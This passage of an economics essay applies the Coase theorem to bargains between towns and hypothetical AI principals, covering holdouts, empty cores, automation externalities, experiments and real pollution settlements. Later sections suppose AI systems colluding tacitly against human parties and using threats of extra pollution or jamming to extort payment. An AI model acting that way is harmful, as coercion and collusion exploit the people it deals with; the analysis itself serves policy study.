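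Excluding people who don't pay isn't always enough either. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) studies club goods, which members share but can keep from outsiders. It gives examples in which the only equilibrium is inefficient, even with clear property rights and no transaction costs, because some people do better by staying out and negotiating access later. Suppose two villages each value filtered water at 60, and a filter for both costs 80. If they split the cost, each gains 20. If one builds it alone, the other can later pay 30 for access and gain 30, while the builder gains only 10. Each village would therefore rather wait for the other to build, but if both wait, the filter doesn't get built.

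### When everyone has a veto

Agreement becomes harder to reach as a group grows if a single decision binds everybody and everybody has to agree to it. In an ordinary market, by contrast, large numbers help because a buyer can pass over a seller who asks too much. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied groups in which each member privately knows what a "yes" is worth to them and the members' values are independent. They proved that, under very mild conditions, the chance of the group reaching an efficient "yes" falls to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows that "yes" is the efficient answer.

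For example, suppose level 1 harms only households with a sick member, each of which loses 2, and that each household has a one-in-six chance of having a sick member. The town's total expected loss is still 20. The AI can't tell which households are affected, and a household with a sick member won't agree for less than 2.

Any household can claim to have a sick member. In a town of 60 households, one more claim hardly changes the chance that the deal goes through, so healthy households will also make the claim unless they are paid about as much for being honest. Either way, the AI would have to pay about 2 to every household, or 120 in all, for a permission worth 70. A rule that cancelled the deal whenever claims exceeded a set limit could discourage false claims. But in a large town with many genuine cases, a limit strict enough to keep people honest would prevent almost every deal.

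The problem goes away if the AI can afford to pay every household the most that any household could lose. If no household could lose more than 1, the AI could offer each of them 1, spend 60 in total and still keep 10.

Otherwise the town has to give up the individual veto, for example by holding a vote. If the AI offered 45, each household would receive 0.75. The 50 or so healthy households would vote yes, and each of the ten with a sick member would end up 1.25 worse off. Those ten would in effect be protected only by a liability rule, with their neighbours setting the damages.

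The neighbours may also set the price much too low. Healthy households lose nothing at level 1, so they would accept 0.1 each, and the AI could pay 6 for permission to do 20 of harm. To prevent this, someone would have to assess what the sick households lose, a task that a property rule was supposed to spare the state.

### Three parties who can't settle

Bargaining can also break down with only three parties and no private information. In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published an example with two firms, A and B, whose smoke harms a laundry, C. Coase's reply, *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* (1981), restates the profits that each possible coalition can earn.

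| Who acts together | Joint profit ($) |
| --- | --- |
| A alone | 3,000 |
| B alone | 8,000 |
| C alone | 24,000 |
| A and B | 15,000 |
| A and C | 31,000 |
| B and C | 36,000 |
| A, B and C | 40,000 |

The best outcome is for A and B to close and for the laundry to earn 40,000 and pay them. Suppose the polluters have the right to pollute, so the laundry needs their agreement. For the deal to be stable, no pair may be able to earn more by leaving it. If x is what each firm receives, then

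- x_A + x_B must be at least 15,000,
- x_A + x_C must be at least 31,000,
- and x_B + x_C must be at least 36,000.

Each firm appears in two of these lines, so adding them up shows that twice the total must be at least 82,000. The three firms would therefore need at least 41,000 between them, but they have only 40,000. In economics, the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by leaving, and here it is empty.

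Aivazian and Callen started from a division of 4,750 for A, 9,750 for B and 25,500 for C, the laundry. B and C together receive 35,250 but could earn 36,000 as a pair, so they leave. A falls back to 3,000 but can tempt B away, because A and B can earn 15,000 together. C can then tempt A away, and the cycle continues without end.

The result depends on who holds the right. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009) explain in *The empty core in the Coase theorem* that if the polluters are liable, the laundry can make them stop. Continued pollution would cost the laundry 16,000, and A and B can offer at most 15,000 for permission. Making the polluters liable therefore gives a stable, efficient outcome, while the other assignment gives a cycle, even though negotiation is free in both cases.

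Coase did not dispute the arithmetic. He worked through six rounds of the cycle, with each new pair splitting its gain evenly, and average profits settled at about 4,333 for A, 9,333 for B and 25,333 for C. All three would do better under the original deal, and they can foresee this. He also noted that ordinary contracts don't let people leave whenever they like. A and B could each promise to pay 10,000 per period if they reopened, and the laundry could promise 20,000 to whichever firm it cut out. With those penalties, no pair would gain by leaving.

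This is a good answer if a court enforces the penalties. Vind (1992), in *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem*, objects that barring pairs from leaving is unrealistic and hard to enforce. If A and B are AI principals and C is a town, the answer works only once the two sides can make their promises binding.

Coase ended by comparing the study of a world without transaction costs to divining the future from the entrails of a goose. But real transaction costs can make an empty core either more or less likely. Aivazian and Callen replied in 2003 that if costs rise steeply with the number of parties, they hurt the three-way deal most and make an empty core more likely. Guzzini and Palestrini show that a fixed cost per deal makes it less likely. In the example above, a fee of 2,000 per agreement would lower both the three-way total and half the sum of the pairs to 38,000, so the three-way total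 would be just enough for a stable division.

Cheap AI negotiators would remove that fee and start the cycle again. Robson (2012), in *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining*, compares the three-party problem to a majority game, in which any two players can outvote the third. He shows that the theorem fails exactly when the core of that game is empty. Guzzini and Palestrini suggest that reputation could replace the fee. If breaking an agreement makes each later one more expensive, the three-way deal can become stable, but the parties still might not reach it.

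In *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem* (Aivazian, Callen and McCracken, 2009), laboratory subjects bargained in games with and without a core and under different property rights. Whether a core existed made an important difference, and subjects had similar trouble when the core was empty and the rights were also ill defined. This is a reason to define rights well even where they can't guarantee a deal.

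### Krier's bargaining club

Krier proposes a voluntary club to deal with holdouts. Suppose a developer needs every homeowner on a site to agree. Each owner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, all the owners receive the same "clearing price". Krier says that owners do best to enter their true price, because an owner who asks for more might cause the deal to fail and wouldn't be paid more if it went through.

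The owner whose number sets the price can gain by overstating it. Everybody has to agree, so the common price can't be lower than the highest minimum any owner enters. Take two owners who would accept 10 and 20, and a developer who values the site at 100. If both owners are honest, each receives 20. If the second owner enters 45 instead, each receives 45. The total of 90 is still below 100, so the sale goes ahead and the second owner gains 25 by lying.

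The risk of losing the deal limits how much an owner overstates but doesn't remove the incentive to do so. Suppose the owners think the site is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 200 to the developer. If the second owner enters a, the deal goes through with probability 1 − a/100 and brings a gain of a − 20. The best entry is 60, which gives a 40% chance of a deal, compared with 80% if both owners are honest.

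Other rules would make honesty safe, but each has a cost:

- The club could pay each owner the developer's value minus the other owner's entry. Neither owner could then raise their own payment by lying. But one would receive 80 and the other 90, and the developer has only 100.
- The club could offer a fixed 50 to each. This costs exactly 100, but it loses a good deal with owners who would accept 5 and 60.

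The club does work when the developer doesn't need every owner to sell. If either of two plots would suit, the developer can buy from the owner who asks for less and pay the price the other asked. If one owner would accept 10 and the other asks for 20, the first receives 20 and can't raise that by asking for more. Owners state the lowest price they would accept because they compete with each other, and they don't compete when the developer needs every plot or the AI needs every household's consent.

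Even if every household is honest about the lowest payment it would accept, the deal might still fail. In the town where some households have a sick member, the highest of these minimums is 2, and the AI can't afford to pay everyone that much.

### A tax on the price an owner names

Krier expects some owners to name absurd prices to block a project. He suggests charging them a "Harberger-style tax", a percentage of the price they claim, paid at regular intervals. An owner who says a property is worth $10 million would have to pay tax on that amount.

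In the usual version of this tax, the owner must also sell to anyone who offers the declared price. Krier doesn't mention this duty, but the tax needs something like it. Otherwise owners could declare a price of almost nothing for years, then raise it enormously when a developer arrived.

If owners must sell at the price they declare, the tax rate has to be set carefully. At a 5% tax, each extra dollar on the declared price costs the owner five cents a year and brings in a dollar only if somebody buys. If the chance of a sale is 10% a year, the owner still gains by overstating the price. If the chance is 1%, the owner does better to declare less than the property is worth and accept the small risk of having to sell at that price. Owners have a reason to declare the true value only when the tax rate is close to the yearly chance of a sale, which somebody would have to estimate for each kind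 of property.

The larger problem is that nobody's ownership is secure. A person whose home is worth $500,000 to them would pay $25,000 a year at a 5% rate to declare that price. Someone who couldn't afford this would have to declare less, and a stranger could then buy the home at the lower price without the owner's consent. This is close to a liability rule, except that the owner sets the damages and must pay more to set them higher. A rich AI principal could put high prices on everything it owned and buy whatever humans could only afford to price low.

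It also conflicts with Krier's view that basic property rights should stay stable so that people will invest. He could limit the damage by charging the tax only while an owner is blocking an actual proposal. Homeowners would then pay no tax most of the time, but anyone could impose it on a neighbour by making a proposal.

Krier would go further and make any coalition that vetoes a project reimburse the people who lose by the veto, such as renters who would have had cheaper homes. This would discourage selfish vetoes, but it can also reverse who holds the right. If a town with a right to clean water refused level 1 and had to reimburse the AI for its lost gain, it would owe 70, so it would do better to accept 20 of harm without compensation.

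### When firms can't agree to automate less

Krier's proposals deal with people who can block a project. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a harm that every firm both causes and suffers, and that no firm needs permission to cause. When firms replace workers with AI, the workers have less to spend, and all the firms lose customers.

In the model, several identical firms each choose what share of their jobs to automate. Suppose a worker costs 100 and an AI costs 30, so automating a job saves 70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost wage elsewhere and would have spent half of the rest in this industry, so the industry loses 35 in sales. Seven firms share that loss equally, so the firm that automated the job loses only 5. Integrating the AI also costs more with each job, rising from 0 for the first to 100 for the last.

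A firm deciding alone compares a net saving of 65 with the cost of integration and automates 65% of its jobs. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole 35, compare a net saving of 35 with that cost, and automate only 35%. The table gives each firm's gain per original job compared with no automation.

| What the seven firms do | Share of jobs automated | Gain per job |
| --- | --- | --- |
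| All cooperate | 35% | 6.1 |
| Each decides alone | 65% | 1.6 |
| Six cooperate and one stays out | 40% in the six, 65% in the other | 4.8 for the six, 9.1 for the other |

Workers and owners are both worse off when each firm decides alone how much to automate. Even a firm that foresees this does best by automating 65%, whatever its rivals do.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas first consider a bargain between a firm and its own workers, with an AI agent negotiating for each worker. If the workers win severance pay, the firm automates less and the workers have more to spend. With severance of 20, the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them together falls from 30 percentage points to about 21. Closing the gap would take severance of 70, which is all the income that the worker fails to recover. The rest of the harm falls on rival firms, which have no part in the talks.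 The rival firms' workers still have their jobs and wages, so those workers have nothing to bargain about.

An agreement among all seven firms would cover the whole harm. But a firm that openly left it would gain 9.1 instead of 6.1, even after the other six adjusted. With these numbers, members of any coalition of more than three firms have a reason to leave, which is Dixit and Olson's participation problem again. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that rivals can't observe how much a firm has automated, that each firm's contribution to the harm is too small to justify a negotiation, and that automation is hard to undo, so punishment for cheating comes too late. They conclude that the obstacle is incentives and not transaction costs, and recommend a tax on each automated job, which would be 30 in this example.

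They are right that making negotiation easier wouldn't help, but they count only the costs of negotiating as transaction costs. Coase also counted the cost of checking that the other side keeps its word, and two of their reasons, the number of firms and the difficulty of observing automation, are transaction costs in his sense. If the firms could see each other's automation and sign enforceable contracts, they would no longer gain by cheating on the agreement. Firms could still refuse to sign, so some coercion would be necessary. The tax provides that coercion, and a tax authority can demand the payroll and purchase records that rivals can't see.

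The model covers one industry and one period, and its result depends on displaced workers not finding equally good pay. If they moved to better-paid work, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that layoffs are not yet large enough for the effect to show clearly, and they describe their finding as a structural vulnerability, not a crisis under way.

### If AI systems combine more easily than people

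AI principals may find this easier than humans do. Copies of one system that share a single goal have no reason to free-ride or hold out against each other. Systems with different goals might be able to inspect one another, prove what they want and commit to a joint plan. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research in which pricing algorithms spontaneously learned to collude, though one of the papers they cite is about how fragile such collusion is.

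However, copies of an AI can still be rivals, like any other firms, if each wants its *own* plant to prosper. An AI might also be no better than human researchers at working out another system's goals.

If the AIs can combine, more deals may succeed, but humans may get less from them. Suppose humans own the laundry in the laundry example, and A and B are AI principals that always act as one, leaving only two parties. A and B can earn 15,000 without the laundry, and the laundry can earn 24,000 without them, so any division of the 40,000 that gives each side at least that much is stable. The cycle ends and the pollution stops, but the laundry can get at most 25,000, less than the 25,333 it averaged in Coase's version of the endless cycle.

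The same thing can happen when the humans hold the right. Suppose two AI principals want the town's only permission for level 1, which is worth 70 to each. If they compete, they bid the price up to nearly 70. If they share a goal, one of them doesn't bid, and the town bargains with a single buyer, where an even split gives it 45. A law against collusion would be hard to apply, because two copies of an AI can reach the same decision without exchanging a message.

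Humans do worst when they have to pay. The AIs can act together and ask for close to 60 for cutting back to level 1, while the 60 households struggle to raise even 30. AI delegates would help the households find each other. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition in a nanosecond and naming a joint price for a factory's pollution. That speed is useful when the residents will be paid, because people want to join a group about to receive money, but much less useful when they have to contribute, because a loyal delegate will notice that its client does better by staying out.

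This also weakens Christiano's strategy-stealing argument, which relies on humans forming 99 coalitions. Human-held resources are divided among billions of people, and an AI that is already united can act before they organise. Governments come closest to such coalitions because they can tax people who would rather not contribute. But no government can tax another, so each country has a reason to let its neighbours pay for any harm that crosses borders.

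## Comparing the plan with bargains people have struck

In theory, bargains can fail in many ways, but people do strike them, and economists have studied a good number. These studies can't refute the Coase theorem, as Medema points out, but they help show which of its assumptions matter most in practice.

### Students with a list of payments

Hoffman and Spitzer (1982), in *The Coase Theorem*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. A coin toss made one of two students the "controller", who could choose any row from a list of payments without the other's agreement. In one version, the controller's best row paid the controller $12 and the other student nothing. Another row paid the controller $10 and the other student $4. This raised the total by $2, but the controller would lose $2 by choosing it unless the other student handed over part of the $4. The two could talk, and the experimenters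 enforced any agreement they signed.

McAdams (1998), who reviewed these experiments, reports that 23 of 24 pairs chose the row with the largest total. When each student saw only their own payments but could tell the other about them, 19 of 20 pairs still chose it. Students did worst in groups of three where two people shared control and everyone saw only their own payments. Only 9 of those 15 groups chose the row with the largest total.

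In 1985, Harrison and McKee used a similar list to test what students would do if they couldn't pay each other, which Hoffman and Spitzer hadn't checked. None of the 12 decisions made without side payments reached the best total, compared with 15 of 17 when one student was in control and side payments were allowed. So the side payments accounted for the difference, as Coase's argument implies.

People might bargain less calmly over a physical harm than over money. To test this, Coursey, Hoffman and Spitzer had pairs of students bargain over tasting a very bitter liquid. If one student held it in their mouth for 20 seconds, the other received $20, and otherwise nothing. Other people had valued avoiding the taste at $4 on average, so the efficient outcome was for the first student to taste it. This happened in 38 of 40 trials, including 16 of the 18 in which that student had the right to refuse.

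Larger groups also did well. Hoffman and Spitzer tested groups of up to 20 in a 1986 paper, and 93% of 445 decisions were efficient. In groups of 10 and 20, 98% were. These results look much better than the theory of large groups would suggest, and they concluded that courts should presume that people will bargain to an efficient result in many ordinary disputes between neighbours.

McAdams thinks this goes too far. The researchers had brought the students together and invited them to bargain, but a person living next to noisy kennels may never think of offering the owner money. In Dixit and Olson's model, bargaining breaks down because people choose not to join the negotiation, but the students in the laboratory had already joined.

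Most of these bargains were also about a single choice. In a 1988 experiment, Stewart Schwab instead had students negotiate labour contracts that covered wages, holidays, noise and the company's right to move work elsewhere. Only 20% of the 108 contracts captured every possible gain. The students were working for a grade instead of money, so they may not have tried as hard. But a settlement between humans and AI systems would have to cover many kinds of rights, which makes Schwab's contracts a closer match than bargains over a single list of payments.

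### Why the students shared so evenly

The students were much more generous than theory predicted. Hoffman and Spitzer explain in *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness* (1985) that a controller who could take $12 alone should never accept less. If the two students split the $2 gain from cooperating evenly, the controller should end up with $13 and the other student with $1. But in the 1982 experiments, more than half of the 114 bargains ended within a dollar of an even split, which would have given the controller $7, at least $5 less than theory predicted.

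On the river, this kind of sharing would cancel the advantage of holding the right. The total at level 1 is 50, so an even split would leave the AI and the town with 25 each. If the AI held the right to discharge, it would cut back to level 1 and pay the town 45, whereas in the original example the town pays the AI 45 and the AI ends with 115.

The 1985 experiment tested whether students shared because they had won control by luck. Some controllers won their position in a simple game and were told they had earned it. Near-even splits fell from 61% among students who were not told this to 32% in this group, and over 90% of the agreements were still efficient. Harrison and McKee found that higher stakes also reduced sharing. When the gain from cooperating rose from $1 to $2, equal splits fell from 9 of 15 bargains to 1 of 9, though these samples are small.

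An AI principal that built its plant with its own resources would be more like the controllers who earned their position, and the stakes would be far higher than $2. A language model might have learned some human habits of sharing, and GPT-4o did make generous offers in the chip-trading games, but the town has no good reason to rely on this.

A sense of fairness can also prevent a deal. McAdams suggests that people might refuse to pay a polluter to stop, even if paying would leave them better off. The students who chose from a list of payments had no such reason to refuse, because the experimenters never told them that one was harming the other.

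### The endowment effect

In a 1990 paper, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler tested whether people trade as readily as the theorem assumes. They gave coffee mugs to 22 students chosen at random from a class of 44, then let the class buy and sell them. The 22 students who liked the mugs most should have ended up with them. By chance, about half of those students would already have one, so about 11 mugs should have changed hands. The class traded four times and made between one and four sales each time.

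The same students traded tokens with a fixed cash value about as often as theory predicted, so the market itself was not the problem. But the typical mug owner wanted about twice as much for a mug as the typical non-owner would pay.

Economists still disagree about the cause. Medema describes experiments by Plott and Zeiler that suggest such gaps arise because subjects misunderstand the task. Tunçel and Hammitt reviewed many studies and found that the gap is real, shrinks with experience, and is larger for environmental goods and for health and safety than for ordinary private goods.

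In the river example, the townspeople would have to greatly overvalue clean water to prevent a deal. If they asked for twice their loss, as the mug owners did, their price for level 1 would be 40, still well below the AI's gain of 70. But they would be selling clean water, perhaps for the first time, and Tunçel and Hammitt found the largest gaps under these conditions.

The endowment effect may also depend on how a right is protected. The appendix to Medema's article cites a 1998 finding by Rachlinski and Jourden that the effect appears when people can refuse to sell, but not when they can only collect damages. This favors damages, although people who care deeply about a river may see the ability to refuse as the main point of having the right.

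### Neighbours who won't bargain

For a 1999 study, Ward Farnsworth looked for bargaining in 20 nuisance cases, in which one neighbour sued another over something like noise or smell. The cases resembled those Coase had discussed, transaction costs seemed low, and the court had given the right to one side. The lawyers he contacted said nobody in any of the cases tried to bargain after the judgment. They blamed bitterness between the parties and an unwillingness to trade the right for cash.

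Medema lists several explanations. Bitterness might count as a transaction cost, or the winners might have shown an endowment effect. Richard Posner suggested that the courts may have given the right to whoever valued it most, which would leave the parties no reason to trade it. However, the lawyers thought there would have been no bargaining if the other side had won. Posner also noted that 20 cases are too few for statistical conclusions.

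These neighbours were probably among the least likely to make a deal, since each had fought a lawsuit to the end, while many others settle before trial. Farnsworth's study is therefore better evidence about neighbours who have gone to trial than about neighbours in general. The plant and the town would do better to settle their rights before the first serious quarrel.

People can read the same facts differently even before a trial. McAdams describes a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, in which pairs of students read the file of a real accident case and then tried to agree on compensation. When the students learned which side they were on only after reading the file, 94% of pairs settled, compared with 72% when they knew beforehand, because each side then read the file in its own favour. In a dispute between humans and an AI, every human would know their side from the start,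 like the students who settled less often.

Some neighbours deal with harms without courts or negotiation. In 1982, Robert Ellickson studied ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, where cattle wandered onto other people's land, as in Coase's own example. Medema explains that the outcome was often the same whatever the law said, as the theorem predicts, but for a different reason. People mostly ignored the law and followed a local custom that owners are responsible for what their animals do, instead of bargaining over their legal rights.

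Learning and enforcing the law would have cost them more than following the custom. They also expected to deal with each other for years on many other matters, so they had reason to stay on good terms. An AI and a town could develop customs too if they had many small dealings with each other. But customs take time to form and may give little guidance on new kinds of harm.

### How long the first allocation lasts

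If people bargain well, changing who holds a right should not change the outcome. Kenneth Vogel studied such a change in nineteenth-century California, where the law had once left farmers to fence cattle out but later made ranchers liable for the damage their cattle did. Crop output rose significantly, while cattle output rose in some cases and fell in others. The law clearly mattered, but Vogel saw this as a warning about real conditions, not as a test of the Coase theorem.

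Divorce law gives a more favourable result. In 1977, Becker, Landes and Michael argued that the number of divorces shouldn't depend on whether both spouses have to agree, because a spouse who wants to leave can pay the other to consent. The divorce rate jumped when many US states began to let either spouse divorce without the other's consent, but Justin Wolfers found in 2006 that the effect had largely disappeared within a decade. Elizabeth Peters had found earlier that divorce settlements were smaller in those states, as one would expect if a spouse no longer had to buy the other's consent.

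Some people's lives changed even though the number of divorces stayed similar. Medema's *Appendix* lists studies of women's employment, the division of property, domestic violence and women's suicides, which it says tend to point against invariance. The right to refuse can therefore affect how people treat each other even when it hardly changes the outcome they bargain over. Likewise, the river's condition could stay the same under both assignments while the town's position in every other dealing with the AI changed.

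The slowest case is farmland in Georgia. In the early nineteenth century, the state gave away frontier land by lottery, in parcels that varied in size by district. If owners could trade freely, farms should soon have reached whatever size suited the land. Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie found in 2014 that farm sizes matched the original parcels for 50 to 80 years, and that the pattern took about 150 years to disappear. Medema quotes their conclusion that invariance may be "operative in the very long run".

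If this took 150 years for land, which is easy to trade, a poor initial division between humans and AI systems could last a very long time. AI delegates might speed up the trading, but the two sides' wealth and power could change a great deal in the meantime.

### Deals over real pollution

Deryugina and colleagues collected real-world cases in which polluters and victims reached agreements. One is Cheshire, Ohio, a village near a coal-fired power plant. Residents worried about the health effects of the plant's ash, and in 2002 American Electric Power bought all 90 houses for well above their market value. By this account, all 221 residents left. The residents' lawyers had threatened to sue, but nobody did.

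This resembles Coase's example of the farmer who takes payment to leave the field bare, because the plant kept running and the victims moved. The company also avoided the veto problem from the previous section, because it could buy each house separately. A household that refused to sell would not have closed the plant or stopped the other sales. Such a purchase works only if the victims have somewhere else to go, so an AI could buy out one town on one river but not everyone who breathes the same air.

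The Vittel mineral water company had to pay nearby farmers to reduce the nitrate getting into its spring, because the amount was within the legal limit. It bought some farms and signed long-term contracts with 26 farmers, who received money upfront, a yearly fee and technical help in return for using as little nitrogen fertiliser as possible. An attempt to form a farmers' union failed because some preferred to act alone, and each farmer's bargaining power fell as others signed. The town's households in the river example could lose bargaining power in the same way if the AI approached them one by one.

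The Rhine case is closer to the river example because no court had power over all the parties. A potash mine owned by the French state had dumped salt into the river since 1931, which damaged farming and drinking water in the Netherlands. In 1972, France, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands agreed to compensate the mine for the profit it lost by dumping less. Germany and Switzerland helped to pay because their own companies also polluted the river, and they preferred cleaning up the French mine to cutting that pollution.

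| Who | Role on the Rhine | Share of the cost in 1972 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France | Owner of the mine | 30% |
| Netherlands | Victim downstream | 34% |
| Germany and Switzerland | Other polluters | 36% |

The victim paid the second-largest share in the table, more than the owner of the mine. The Netherlands at one point recalled its ambassador to France over the dispute, but the talks continued. A 1991 revision had the polluters pay 91% of the cost of reducing emissions. It also moved a quarter of the money to purifying water in the Netherlands, which had become the cheaper remedy. The agreement lasted partly because the four governments could revise it as circumstances changed.

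The main failure was in north-western Russia, where Finland, with support from Norway and Sweden, tried for about a decade to pay for cleaner metal smelters in Karelia and on the Kola Peninsula. Deryugina and colleagues blame the chaos after the end of the Soviet Union and the difficulty of writing and enforcing contracts in Russia. The Nordic countries had the money and a clear reason to pay, but they couldn't be sure of getting cleaner air in return.

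Another case on the same peninsula went differently. The Severonickel smelter agreed to pay a nearby nature reserve $300,000 a year after a lawsuit it was likely to lose. This deal was easier to check because the smelter was compensating the reserve for pollution, not promising to cut it. The reserve could also turn to a court, which the Nordic governments could not do.

Agreement also gets harder as the number of parties grows. When several companies pump from one oil field, each has a reason to pump too fast, before the others take the oil. Libecap and Wiggins found that four or five companies could agree on limits, while 10 to 12 could agree only to ask the state to step in. With more than 12, they couldn't agree on anything. These businesses had lawyers and a large shared gain to bargain over, yet they failed at group sizes where Hoffman and Spitzer's students nearly always succeeded.

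When a deal involves a large population, someone usually acts on the population's behalf. In Santa Maria, California, the city council taxed residents near a foul-smelling cattle feedlot and used the money to pay the owner to close it. Environmental groups have likewise bought fishing permits for people who wanted to protect the sea floor.

Each of these cases shows that a deal made the parties better off by their own judgement, but not that it was the best deal possible. The collection probably also makes bargaining look more successful than it is, because a deal that nobody proposed leaves no record. On the other hand, small private bargains between neighbours also go unrecorded, which would have the opposite effect.

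### Which of these conditions humans and AIs would share

The successful deals outside the laboratory mostly involved a few parties, or one body that acted for many. A handful of AI principals could negotiate with governments on roughly the scale of the Rhine talks. Thousands of AI systems with different goals would be far more parties than there were when the oil companies gave up. AI delegates could help them exchange offers, but the effort of talking hindered the oil companies less than their private information did, since each knew things about its own wells that the others didn't.

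People could also measure the harm, or something close to it. Inspectors can measure salt in a river and nitrate in a spring, and the residents of Cheshire could see whether the company had bought their houses. Humans and AIs could have this advantage for discharges and network traffic, but not for a one-in-a-million risk of disaster or where the AI controls the instruments.

The condition most clearly missing is a state that can enforce the contract. The residents of Cheshire could threaten to sue, but a town cannot sue an AI principal today. The Rhine agreement is encouraging because four governments managed without a higher court, though they had other ways to put pressure on each other and expected to be neighbours for good. The Kola case is a better guide to what happens when one side can't rely on the other's promises.

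An AI and a town might have a long relationship too, but the custom in Shasta County also depended on neighbours needing each other. A rancher whose cattle stray this year may need help from the same neighbour next year. The harm on the river only flows downstream, so the AI would need some other reason to value the town's goodwill, such as electricity or repairs that the town provides. If the AI stopped needing these, treaties between unequal peoples might be a better comparison.

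No published study appears to test the Coase theorem between humans and AI principals. Researchers could make a language model the controller in Hoffman and Spitzer's experiment and see whether it shares the $14 evenly. But today's models have no secure property and no clear use for the money, so the result would reveal more about how they imitate people than about what an AI would do with its own resources.

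## Keeping threats out of the bargain

The AI in the river example pollutes because polluting is profitable, and the harm to the town is a by-product. But once the town is willing to pay for a cleaner river, the AI can also make money by threatening harm that it would otherwise have no reason to cause.

Suppose the plant can also run at level 3, where it pumps out old waste that it could leave in its tanks. Pumping is expensive, so the AI earns only 60 at level 3, compared with 100 at level 2, and level 3 costs the town 200. To tell whether a harm is a by-product or a threat, we can ask what the AI would do if nobody could pay it to stop. If it had the right to discharge, it would choose level 2, so it would lose income by cutting back from there. It would never choose level 3, so it gives up nothing by agreeing not to.

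Even if the AI had a legal right to go to level 3, that wouldn't settle the matter. A photographer who catches a temperance campaigner drinking whiskey may legally give the picture to a newspaper, but he commits blackmail if he demands money from the campaigner to keep it private. *Coercion, Threats, and the Puzzle of Blackmail* (1996) argues that the key to such cases is coercion and how a threat affects the validity of the victim's consent. This complicates Coasean bargaining, which relies on consent to show that a deal benefits both sides.

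Threatening to leave is more like making an honest offer. Suppose the town has the right to clean water and each side would get 25 from a deal. If the AI could earn 40 on another river, it can insist on at least 40, because it would leave for anything less. If it could earn only 10 there, the town can ignore the threat. In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, Ray and Vohra (2024) similarly treat the threat of a group breaking away from a larger deal as a limit on how the parties can split the gain, not as a change to the point from which they measure it.

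### What a threat is worth

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory of bargaining to situations where threats matter. In his solution, each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and these two commitments fix the disagreement point. If the parties can pay each other in a common currency, they then choose the joint action with the highest total payoff and evenly split the gain over the disagreement point.

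Let S be the highest total, which is 50 on the river, and let a and t be what the AI and the town get if the talks fail. The gain from agreeing is S − a − t. The AI gets a plus half of this gain, so

AI's payoff = ½ × (S + a − t).

The AI therefore wants the gap between a and t to be as large as possible. Threatening level 3 instead of level 2 lowers a by 40 but t by 120. The gap grows by 80, so the AI's payoff rises by half of that.

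| What happens if the talks fail | Payoffs with no deal (AI, town) | Payment for level 1 | Final payoffs (AI, town) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI discharges at level 2 | 100, −80 | Town pays 45 | 115, −65 |
| The AI discharges at level 3 | 60, −200 | Town pays 85 | 155, −105 |
| An authority enforces the town's right to clean water | 0, 0 | AI pays 45 | 25, 25 |

The plant ends up at level 1 in every row and the total is always 50, so the threat is consistent with the theorem's efficiency claim. But the threat makes bargaining a much worse remedy for the town. The town loses 105, whereas it would have lost 80 if the two sides had been unable to bargain, because the AI would then have gone to level 2. The deal is still better for the town than level 3, but the AI would have had no reason to go to level 3 without the prospect of a deal.

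An enforced right to clean water protects the town from this threat, but not from threats to other things it owns. Suppose the AI could also jam the town's phone network, which would cost the AI 10 and the town 60. The payoffs with no deal are then −10 for the AI and −60 for the town, so the deal they reach leaves the AI with 50 and the town with 0. The AI pays the town 20 for level 1, which only covers the harm. The town needs enforced rights over everything the AI could damage, or the AI can threaten one thing to get a better price for another.

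The town can make threats too. If it supplies the plant's electricity, it might threaten to cut off the power, which would lower the AI's payoff by 90 and its own by 10. If the AI also threatens level 3, the payoffs with no deal become −30 and −210, and the final payoffs return to 115 and −65. The two threats cancel out, but if the talks failed and both sides carried out their threats, they would lose a total of 240.

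### The economists' argument about extortion

Coase heard this objection before he published his famous article. According to Medema (2020), Coase credited it in *Blackmail* (1988) to David Cavers of Harvard Law School, a fellow with him at a research centre in Stanford in 1958–59. The debate in print began in 1964, when Stanislaw Wellisz joked that Coase's analysis opened up "magnificent business prospects" for anyone who could annoy other people enough. In 1970, Jerome Rothenberg predicted that selling protection from harm would become a profitable industry.

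Mumey, Shoup and several other economists discussed this charge in 1971. Medema explains that critics worried that victims, as well as polluters, could make threats. If the plant had to pay damages, for example, somebody could threaten to open a fish farm just below its outflow and ask for money to stay away. He sees extortion as a variation on the problem of payments attracting new plants, since in both cases people try to profit from the bargaining itself.

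The theorem's defenders replied that a threat only moves money between the parties, so the outcome is inefficient only if making the threat uses up resources. Coase had already excluded spending "solely to establish a claim" in a footnote to his 1959 paper on radio. He didn't repeat the exclusion in 1960, which Medema calls a mystery. Some defenders argued that the assumption of zero transaction costs excludes such spending anyway. Shoup objected that in practice extortion always uses resources. Medema thinks this objection makes the theorem less relevant but doesn't refute it.

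In the river example, the resources would go toward making the AI's threat credible. If the talks failed, the AI would rather go to level 2 and earn 100 than to level 3 and earn 60, so the town might not believe the threat. In the game theory textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, Rasmusen (2005) discusses a similar problem with nuisance suits, which are meritless lawsuits that people bring in the hope of a settlement. A plaintiff can make such a threat credible by paying some of the costs early, because costs already paid are no longer a reason to drop the case.

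The AI could likewise spend 40 on pumping before the talks begin. Level 3 would then bring in a further 100, the same as level 2, so the AI would lose nothing more by carrying out its threat. Nash's formula would give the AI ½ × (50 + 100 + 200) = 175, or 135 after subtracting the 40 spent on pumping, and leave the town with −125. The discharge would still be at level 1, but their combined total would fall from 50 to 10.

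The town also has a reason to spend money. Suppose it could build an emergency water supply for 30 that would cap the harm from level 3 at 80. The AI would then do better to go back to threatening level 2, and the town would end up with −65 − 30 = −95 instead of −105. The town gains by building the supply, but the supply's only use is to weaken a threat.

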